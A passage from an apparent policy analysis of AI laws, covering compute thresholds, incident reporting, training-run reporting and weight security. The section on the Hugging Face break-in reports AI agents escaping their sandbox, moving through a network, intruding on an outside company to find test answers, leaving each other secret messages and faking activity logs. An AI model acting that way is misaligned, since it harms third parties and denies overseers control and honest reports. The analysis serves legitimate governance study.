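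The department can only recommend changes. A bill based on its first report and passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the time of signing would take about 8 × 10^24 by then.

The legislature knew that its definition might be too narrow. In a finding reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. It left the problem for later and gave no one the power to act in the meantime.

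### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note in their Carnegie report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all of them rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

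New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California's law, 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distilling a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That would have partly closed a loophole in thresholds that only count operations. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

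New York's incident reporting rules differ from California's mainly in their deadlines. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that New York requires a report within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as New York and California. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises limits on what some states, apparently including Illinois, may do with information about companies' internal use of AI. If an internal assessment finds a threat to national security, a state agency may be unable to tell the federal officials who could respond.

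Using the same definition in three statutes makes compliance simpler for companies, but three legislatures then have to correct any mistake in it. The Bureau of Industry and Security had the same difficulty with copies of its old computer limits, even though they were all in one set of rules.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. To get a true result, its researchers switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. They ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages.

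KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents then found and exploited an unknown flaw in the package service and moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

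Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. A later investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left each other secret messages. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

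At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later added that the law is not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

### Why the law did not require a report

The word "threshold" might suggest that OpenAI's models had used too little compute. The stated reason, however, lay in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

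- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

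Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its elements in July and found each arguable.

On deception, they wrote that the agents might have used every available means to solve the task, and that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The later investigation found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the deception element easier to prove. Snow gave the state's answer before that finding came out.

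The exception for evaluations is also disputed. KQED reads it as exempting the kind of test OpenAI was running, while Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. The test was designed to bring out hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as they know, not to bring out deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words better, since the exception covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and not everything that happens during one.

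The remaining requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk. A small loss at one company is far less serious than 50 deaths, but a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks an outsider does seem to show some increase in that risk. An official could reasonably have decided either way. Arnold and Llerena object to the test's design. Often only an investigation can show whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk, and the purpose of a report is to start one.

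There is no evidence that compute was a second obstacle to reporting. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, Arnold and Llerena call both frontier models, and the officials did not mention compute in their public explanations. If both models had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even a fatal incident. But the incident definition alone excluded the break-in, so lowering the compute threshold would not have changed the result.

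The September 2025 amendments probably mattered more than the number of operations, because they limited some categories to incidents with actual harm. Before that, the bill might have covered a loss of control like this one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered it. But SB 1047 had its own compute and cost tests, so whether he is right depends on figures that OpenAI has not released.

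California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A public list of models that exceed 10^26 operations would partly answer that question. The law's basic transparency report covers details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not state the training compute.

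OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August, after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 16 November, without waiting for new legislation, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

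### California's November review

In September 2026, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures. The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

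*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now write for themselves, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would expand incident reporting and could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, where an AI model designs its successor without human input. Johnson (CalMatters) called the recommendations "sweeping".

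None of the listed proposals changes the 10^26 threshold. Expanded incident reporting would address the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, and testing during training would cover models before their release. But the governor's office says the baseline standards would apply to "all AI developers". Read literally, that includes a student who trains a small model, so legislators will almost certainly need to limit who must comply. That limit matters more as the duties become stricter. For example, SB 53's present definition would provide no basis for ordering the shutdown of a model at 9 × 10^25 operations.

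A cap on recursive self-improvement might need a measure other than compute, because the amount of compute used to build a successor model is weak evidence of whether people or an AI system designed it. Regulators would need to know how a company divides its research between people and AI systems, which is close to what METR tried to measure at Anthropic.

### The dispute over 10^25 in Washington

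Congress has no frontier AI law to revise, so the federal debate is about where to set a first threshold. In October 2026 a draft bill by Anthropic, aimed at large developers, began to circulate on Capitol Hill. It would use compute to determine which frontier models are covered, with the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), citing a copy of the bill that Politico obtained, reports that a model could be blocked only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

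David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

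David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that the rules would help Anthropic and its biggest rivals because large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

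This is partly right, because Sacks's prediction would probably come true under a compute threshold alone. Based on Heim and Koessler's figures for the falling price of computation, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $3.5 million now and will cost less than $1 million by 2030. If compliance costs $2 million per model, it would add more than half to the current cost of training at 10^25 operations, but less than 1 per cent at 10^27.

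One reply to Sacks is that the proposal is meant for large developers. Under a test like California's, a start-up that spent $3.5 million on training would be exempt from the heavier duties until its revenue passed $500 million. This protection depends on how a final bill defines "large" and whether Congress adjusts the revenue threshold as the industry grows. Sacks's objection is strongest in its claim about what would happen "eventually", because a successful AI company can reach high revenue within a few years, though a company of that size can also pay for a safety plan.

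The other reply relies on McCandlish's disclosure, which came four days after Sacks's remarks. Sacks's figure of 10^27 may be right for some leading models, but a threshold near that figure would miss several that advanced the frontier.

### What each side fears

France, Germany and Sacks worry that the thresholds could cover too much. Smaller developers would then have to pay for lawyers and tests, and might decide to stay below the threshold or build on a larger company's model. This concern is more serious in Europe than in California, because crossing the European threshold brings mandatory testing and risk reduction, with large fines for breaches.

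Supporters of a lower threshold worry that a higher one would cover too few models, leaving the public to learn about a dangerous frontier model only if its developer chooses to disclose an incident. Lowering the threshold adds little burden where developers' main duty is to publish a plan and report accidents, but it would add much more if Congress or California required audits.

In 2026 a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover many ordinary models, while one of 10^26 misses some of the best. No threshold between them avoids both problems, because an efficient frontier model and an inefficient ordinary one can use the same amount of compute. Legislators can reduce the burden on ordinary models by attaching light duties to a low threshold and reserving heavier ones for large companies or for models that tests show to be dangerous. They can also let an agency add capable models that fall below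 the threshold, as the EU does.

California's first annual review could bring the two American disputes together. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with federal ones where that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same number. Until then, the department will have to choose its own starting point. The most useful figures for that choice are the training compute of each developer's models, which SB 53 does not require anyone to publish.

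## Training-run reporting when much of a system's capability comes after training

Unlike California, the EU requires developers to report figures on training compute, and the US federal government tried to do so from 2023 to 2025. Both focus reporting on the training run, which makes less sense as systems gain more of their ability after training.

### What developers have had to report

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report. Companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models had to describe their current and planned training, who held the weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and what their safety tests had found. Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

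Until the department wrote its own definitions, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The duty to report clusters applied to machines in a single data centre with fast connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The order also required the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

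The Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would require a company to notify the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds at the time.

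Quarterly reporting was never properly tested. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposed rule as not finalised (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

The EU still requires a provider to give notice within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 operations, or after the provider learns that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts, since they have to reserve the computing power by then. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists.

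The notice is short, giving the amount of compute to two significant figures and explaining how the provider estimated it. The European Commission lists safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents among the documents that follow. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model as having systemic risk. The current text of Article 52, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 52* page, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

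In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported that larger providers were hesitant to share information with the Commission's AI Office, which could not yet penalise them. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them since 2 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

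The American and European duties rest on three assumptions about a training run:

- It has a beginning and an end, so officials can set a date for the report.
- It happens in a place that officials can find, so they can check the report.
- It largely determines what the finished system can do, so information about it helps them judge the danger.

### Capability that does not come from the base model

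Technical change has weakened the last assumption most. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computation on a task while the model is in use.
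- Systems gain comes from tools, software around the model, fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, and teams of agents.
- Asset gain comes from something the original developer lacked, such as classified data or special hardware.

They expect three more sources to matter later: robot bodies, learning during use, and the combined effects of many AI systems interacting.

Reinforcement learning before release counts as part of the model under this definition. A reporting duty can include it by adding up all the compute that went into the model, as the EU and California do. The bureau's 2024 proposal covered any "training run" above 10^26 operations and defined training broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, but it did not specify whether pretraining and later reinforcement learning were one run or two.

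Reinforcement learning also makes computation at inference more useful. Goemans and colleagues note that extra inference did little for earlier models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes two ways the extra computation helps. In sequential scaling, the model reasons for longer before it answers, while in parallel scaling it produces many answers and keeps the best or most common one.

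Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 1 per cent of independent attempts, and a test shows which attempts worked. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and over 99 per cent for 500. Without a reliable test, someone has to pick out a correct answer from hundreds of wrong ones, and much of the benefit disappears.

Goemans and colleagues give two examples of weaker models catching up this way. A technique for combining a model's own answers let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Neither result shows that the weaker model was as good as its stronger rivals at everything.

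Developers can also add capability by giving a model tools. A model that only writes text cannot find out whether its code runs. Developers can surround it with software, often called a scaffold, that runs the code, returns the results and stores notes for later steps. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Outsiders build scaffolds too. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex one around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Scaffolds cost little compared with pretraining, and anyone can copy a published design.

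Teams of agents can divide a task, try several approaches at once and share what they learn. Tests of a single agent would not have shown how hundreds of OpenAI's agents would cooperate in the Hugging Face break-in.

There is less evidence on asset gain, because few people have access to the assets. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. That is probably close to a best case, since such data helps mainly with its own subject. The 2023 order made a similar allowance for data used in training by setting the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one, but it made no allowance for data added later.

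One objection is that a weak base model limits everything people build on it. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve something dangerous with them, even if the best results still need the best model. Both points seem right. Officials can still use a training-run report to guess who will reach a new ability first, but they can learn little from it about what people will be able to do with the model a year after its release. By then, the people adding capabilities may not have trained a model themselves, so they would have no training run to report.

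### Training and inference compute for one model

The size of the gap between training and inference compute affects whether a regulator could simply count both. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. For a model with P parameters that trained on D tokens, inference therefore matches the training compute after this many tokens:

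6 × P × D / (2 × P) = 3 × D

The model's size cancels out of the comparison between inference and pretraining compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its inference compute would match its pretraining compute after 99 trillion tokens. It uses about 49 billion parameters for each token, so inference takes about 9.8 × 10^10 operations per token. The workloads in this table are invented.

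| Use of the model | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long answer | 20,000 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 1 in 5 billion |
| One agent on a long task | 10 million | 9.8 × 10^17 | 1 in 10 million |
| A team of 1,000 such agents | 10 billion | 9.8 × 10^20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A public service with 1 trillion tokens a day, for 99 days | 99 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Equal |

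These figures leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so the figures for agents are somewhat too low. Even so, a single project uses a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, though all users together can easily use more than training did. Google reported that inference took 60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, before chatbots became popular.

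### Law built around pretraining

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that pretraining gave regulators two advantages. Scaling laws let them roughly predict the result of a training run from the chips and data used. They could also concentrate on a few large companies and leave ordinary users alone.

Caputo thought both advantages might soon disappear. If limits on data and other resources stopped pretraining from improving models, leading companies would reach a ceiling he called the "pretraining frontier". Others would catch up, partly because demand for training chips would fall. Regulators would then have to watch many companies trying many different methods, with little idea which would succeed.

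Pretraining has not reached such a ceiling. METR's analysis found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. But the legal argument does not depend on a ceiling, because laws based only on pretraining miss other sources of capability even while pretraining continues to work. Caputo also points out that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI cover "models", although much of the risk may come from the systems and agents that people build with them.

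One of Caputo's suggestions is to count all the compute used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies would report a customer whose inference exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount, unless the customer was trusted or had permission. The table suggests this trigger would be far too high. The team of 1,000 agents would use a ten-thousandth of the training compute, while a popular chatbot would pass it in about three months, so the count would mostly measure popularity. A trigger of 10^20 operations would catch the agents, but it would also catch any customer who processed about a billion tokens, which many ordinary businesses do. Caputo accepts that dangerous use may not take enough computation to stand out.

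### Training without an end

Most current models stop learning when training stops. If developers keep updating a model's weights, it tends to get worse at old tasks as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Goemans and colleagues warn that if researchers solve this problem, a model that passed its safety tests could later become unsafe. A user might cause this on purpose by feeding it bad data, or the model might lose some of its safety training as it learns.

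The European Commission already counts everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run begins, including changes after release, as part of the same model's life. This avoids disputes about when an update becomes a new model. But the duty to notify applies when the model crosses the threshold, and a system that has learned continuously for three years might have little in common with the one described in the notice. Officials would have to rely on the provider's other duties, which include assessing risks throughout the model's life and keeping its documentation up to date.

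Quarterly reports like those in the US proposal would not depend on training ending, but the proposal's trigger would still have been ambiguous for a model that learned a little every day. The developer could treat a day, a year or the model's whole history as the training run. Adding up all the compute since pretraining began would remove this ambiguity, but every long-lived model would then eventually cross a fixed threshold, however slowly it improved.

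Continual learning could also produce many versions of a model at once, if each customer's copy learned from that customer's work. A report on the original model would describe none of them accurately.

### Training in many places

Under the 2023 order, a cluster had to be in a single data centre. The 2024 proposal dropped that condition and required only that the machines be connected by data-centre links faster than 300 gigabits a second. Several buildings with such links would have counted as one cluster, but distant sites connected through the ordinary internet would not. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites than pretraining, because much of the work consists of separate attempts at tasks.

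The cluster rule would have missed some large training runs even when all the chips were in one building. About 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations, enough to make a run reportable, in 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed, but a cluster needed about 100,000 H100s to be reportable. In such cases, the government would have had no cluster report to compare with the developer's report of the run.

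Spreading training over many sites also makes a false or missing report harder to detect. This matters less for a large public company, where many employees could expose the violation, than for a secret project.

### What a regulator could still observe

Officials can ask how many chips a company owns or rents on a certain date without knowing when or where a training run took place. The cluster part of the 2023 order worked roughly this way. Because the same chips can often serve both training and inference, the count would stay useful if work moved between the two. Officials can partly check it against electricity use and cloud bills.

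Officials can also study what companies release. China has required companies to register certain algorithms since 2021, and Caputo notes that the registry now includes frontier AI. He thinks this experience may help China if the number of leading developers grows. He also suggests that regulators with limited staff track new methods instead of companies, because there will probably be fewer methods. That would work only while developers published their methods or described them to the government.

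Officials would lose early warning. A notice before training can give them months to prepare, but testing a released product begins after the public has it. Evaluators working inside the company could recover some of that time, and the AI Office is asking experts for advice on such arrangements, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

### Other events and quantities to report

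Researchers and governments have proposed reports on inference, on capabilities and on everything a company does with its compute. Each kind of report avoids some assumptions about training runs but depends on other assumptions.

| Subject of the report | Assumptions it drops | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Large uses of inference | A run has an end; training determines what a system can do | Dangerous use takes unusual amounts of computation, on servers that a provider can monitor |
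| Capability milestones | All three | Tests reveal what a system can do, and someone repeats them as tools improve |
| All of a company's compute | All three | Compute remains a main input to AI research, and auditors can find it all and tell what it is for |

Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling models during inference, when they are in use. He rated 15 as already having a technical basis in commercial products, which means that a major provider uses the underlying technology, but not that a regulator could rely on it. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five.

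The study's limits matter more than the count of fifteen. Ansari found that the mechanisms are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. None was adequate against a capable state that runs models itself, and fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model. The ratings are also based on models that large commercial providers serve, so they do not apply to open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

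Cloud companies can fairly easily identify a customer who rents a cluster for months. Inference is harder to monitor because requests arrive in huge numbers, often from other programs, and inspecting them can expose private conversations. Goemans and colleagues therefore prefer to combine signals. For example, a sudden rise in computation together with a warning from an automated filter could justify a closer look, unless a verified customer had a good reason for the work. They acknowledge that nobody has studied in depth whether this is commercially, technically and legally feasible. Such monitoring seems more useful to a provider trying to stop misuse of its own model than to a government looking for unknown projects.

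Under **capability milestones**, a developer would report when tests first showed that a system could do something dangerous. The tests would have to include tools and extra inference to account for gains after training. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a person with given resources could get from the model in a given time, because the most anyone could ever get from it is too hard to find. A test that imitates a small criminal group would then allow less computation than one that imitates a government. Developers would test again when someone publishes a better scaffold after release.

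The United States adopted a voluntary scheme of this kind in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. The order leaves agencies to define which models it covers, using a classified process that measures cyber abilities. It asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if agencies define the covered models narrowly or if 30 days is too short. A single review before release also cannot cover what outsiders later build around the model.

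**Company-wide compute accounts.** *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies account for all their compute. A company would log each job with the time used, the type of chip, who started it and often the model or data involved. The logs would also link research jobs to the AI agents that launched them. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

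In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research and 19 per cent to serve customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also produces training data, 7 per cent is idle, and 8 per cent goes to safeguards and other research. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow AI development by moving compute from research to serving customers, and the accounts would show whether they had done so. Shares alone could mislead, though, because a company that doubled its total compute and halved the share for capability research to 32 per cent would be using as much compute for that research as before.

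These accounts avoid the problem of deciding when a run ends, and they include the experiments and reinforcement learning that a count of pretraining leaves out. They do not show what the resulting systems can do or what customers build with them. Companies may also resist providing such accounts, since even Anthropic dropped the part of METR's assessment that covered how the company divides its compute.

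Dean and Larsen expect problems with honesty and classification. Executives might lie, staff might hide work from them, or a company might use outside compute or describe capability research as something else. They would first add the accounts to the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties for false statements. They do not think the basic version could verify a slowdown, but they estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

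If that means 6 per cent of all compute, it is still a large amount. A company with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, the cluster size given in the 2023 order, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year at 40 per cent of full speed. Six per cent of that is nearly 8 × 10^25, and by McCandlish's account many of the Claude models released in 2026 took far less than 10^26 operations to train. An audit could therefore show that a company had moved half its research compute to customers, but could not rule out that it had also trained another frontier model.

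## Weight security and the facts it rests on

Weight security rules concern the file that a training run produces, rather than the run itself, as reporting rules do. A thief could use that file without the developer's safeguards or knowledge. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own plan. Neither law specifies which attackers the protection must stop.

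### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for that question comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which describes 38 ways to steal weights and grades defences by the attackers each would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
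| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year |
| 5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority |

For level 5, the definition requires only that someone could plausibly claim the defences would work.

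At level 2, a developer keeps its weights only on servers, not on laptops. But *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, mentions that some researchers still had weights on their own machines. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) offers a first set of requirements for data centres at level 5, the top of the scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level, which suggests that developers are still some way from it.

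Some companies have made their own security commitments, which they can revise when they like. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends higher RAND security levels for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tightened its security against criminals and other non-state attackers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but did not promise to stop the most sophisticated state operations.

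### An export control that nobody had to follow

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to the items that need an export licence, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Federal Register summary describes a control on certain advanced closed-weight models with both civilian and military uses. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some weights produced abroad. The bureau also warned cloud companies to take care when training a model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and handing over the weights.

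Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that the department's under secretary told officials not to enforce it. The control stayed in the regulations until the bureau removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

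Nobody enforced the export control, so its history doesn't show whether such a control can work. But its trigger had become outdated, because by McCandlish's account it would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Export licensing also wouldn't stop theft, because it restrains only people who apply for licences.

### What weight security assumes

Weight security relies on four facts about today's models:

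- A model's ability sits in one file that someone could copy.
- An outsider would have to spend a lot to train an equal model.
- The file is so large that the developer would notice someone removing it.
- Running the model takes hardware that a thief cannot easily get.

A model's weight file is worth guarding because it could be copied and training is expensive, though its large size and the hardware needed to run it make it easier to protect.

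### Moving the file

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and stores each in one byte. The file is then 10^12 bytes, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a link that carries 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) a second, the transfer takes:

8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

An alert security team might stop a transfer that long, but at 10 gigabits a second the transfer would take only 13 minutes. A developer can give the team more time by capping outbound traffic from the servers that hold the weights. With a cap of 1 megabit a second, the same transfer would take 93 days. Anthropic's 2025 security measures included caps on outbound traffic.

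A cap is harder to set on servers that also answer customers. A service that writes 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out 0.4 terabytes of text, so two and a half days of ordinary answers contain as much data as the weights. The developer would have to monitor each server separately, because a slow theft could go unnoticed in the total. A cap also wouldn't stop an employee from copying the file to a hard drive.

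Capable models are also getting smaller. Ornith (2026), which develops open models, reports that its 397-billion-parameter Ornith-1.5 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on two coding tests. At one byte per parameter, the larger model's weights would take 53 minutes to move over the 1-gigabit link. The weights of the 9-billion-parameter version would take 72 seconds, or 20 hours if the link were capped at 1 megabit.

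### Running a stolen copy

Running a trillion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 13. A thief would probably use 16, worth about $500,000 in 2025. A state or a large criminal group could afford that, and others could rent the chips. Smaller models need far less memory, and Ornith offers a compressed version of its smallest model for phones.

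Hardware matters more to a thief who wants to serve millions of customers or run thousands of agents at once. Export limits on chips can restrict use on that scale, but they offer little protection against a group that needs only one copy of the model to carry out a single attack.

### How quickly a stolen file loses its value

As training methods improve, outsiders can build an equal model for less, so stealing the old one saves them less. Suppose an equal model costs V to train today, a theft costs A, and better methods divide the cost of training by g each year. Theft stops being the cheaper option after this many years:

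log(V / A) / log(g)

If training costs $100 million and a theft costs $1 million, the cost of training falls to the cost of theft in about 4.2 years when g is 3 and two years when g is 10. Falling chip prices would shorten the period. A shortage of skilled staff would lengthen it, because a thief doesn't need most of the people who know how to train a model.

The formula gives an outer limit, but most of the damage from a theft would come early, while few others have the same ability and potential victims have not yet prepared. As long as the original is in service, whoever holds the stolen file can also search it for inputs that defeat the original's safeguards.

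### The floor that open-weight models set

Keeping a model's weights secret can protect only the abilities that open-weight models lack. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, therefore exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one.

Late in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index. In more recent comparisons, the gap depends heavily on the test. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives results from September for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cognition built its own coding model by training K3 further.

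| Coding test | Kimi K3 | Cognition's SWE-2, built on K3 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

Every model in the table scores around 90 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with almost no gap between them. On Terminal-Bench 4, K3 scored less than half as much as the two closed leaders. It also scored below the 37.3 per cent achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already testing in July. A lag of some months therefore seems a fair estimate for late 2026, and a longer lag for the hardest tasks. These are a vendor's figures for coding, and the lag could be quite different in biology.

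SWE-2's results show that an open model's score on release understates what others can get from the model, because other companies can raise the score with more training. Cognition's extra training closed most of the gap between K3 and Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode and about a sixth of the gap on Terminal-Bench 4.

If open models are four months behind the frontier, a company that guards an ordinary frontier model for two years spends most of that time protecting abilities the public can already get from open models. But the need for protection starts before release, since developers use their strongest models internally first. It also lasts longer for any dangerous ability that open models are slow to match.

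### Stealing the method instead

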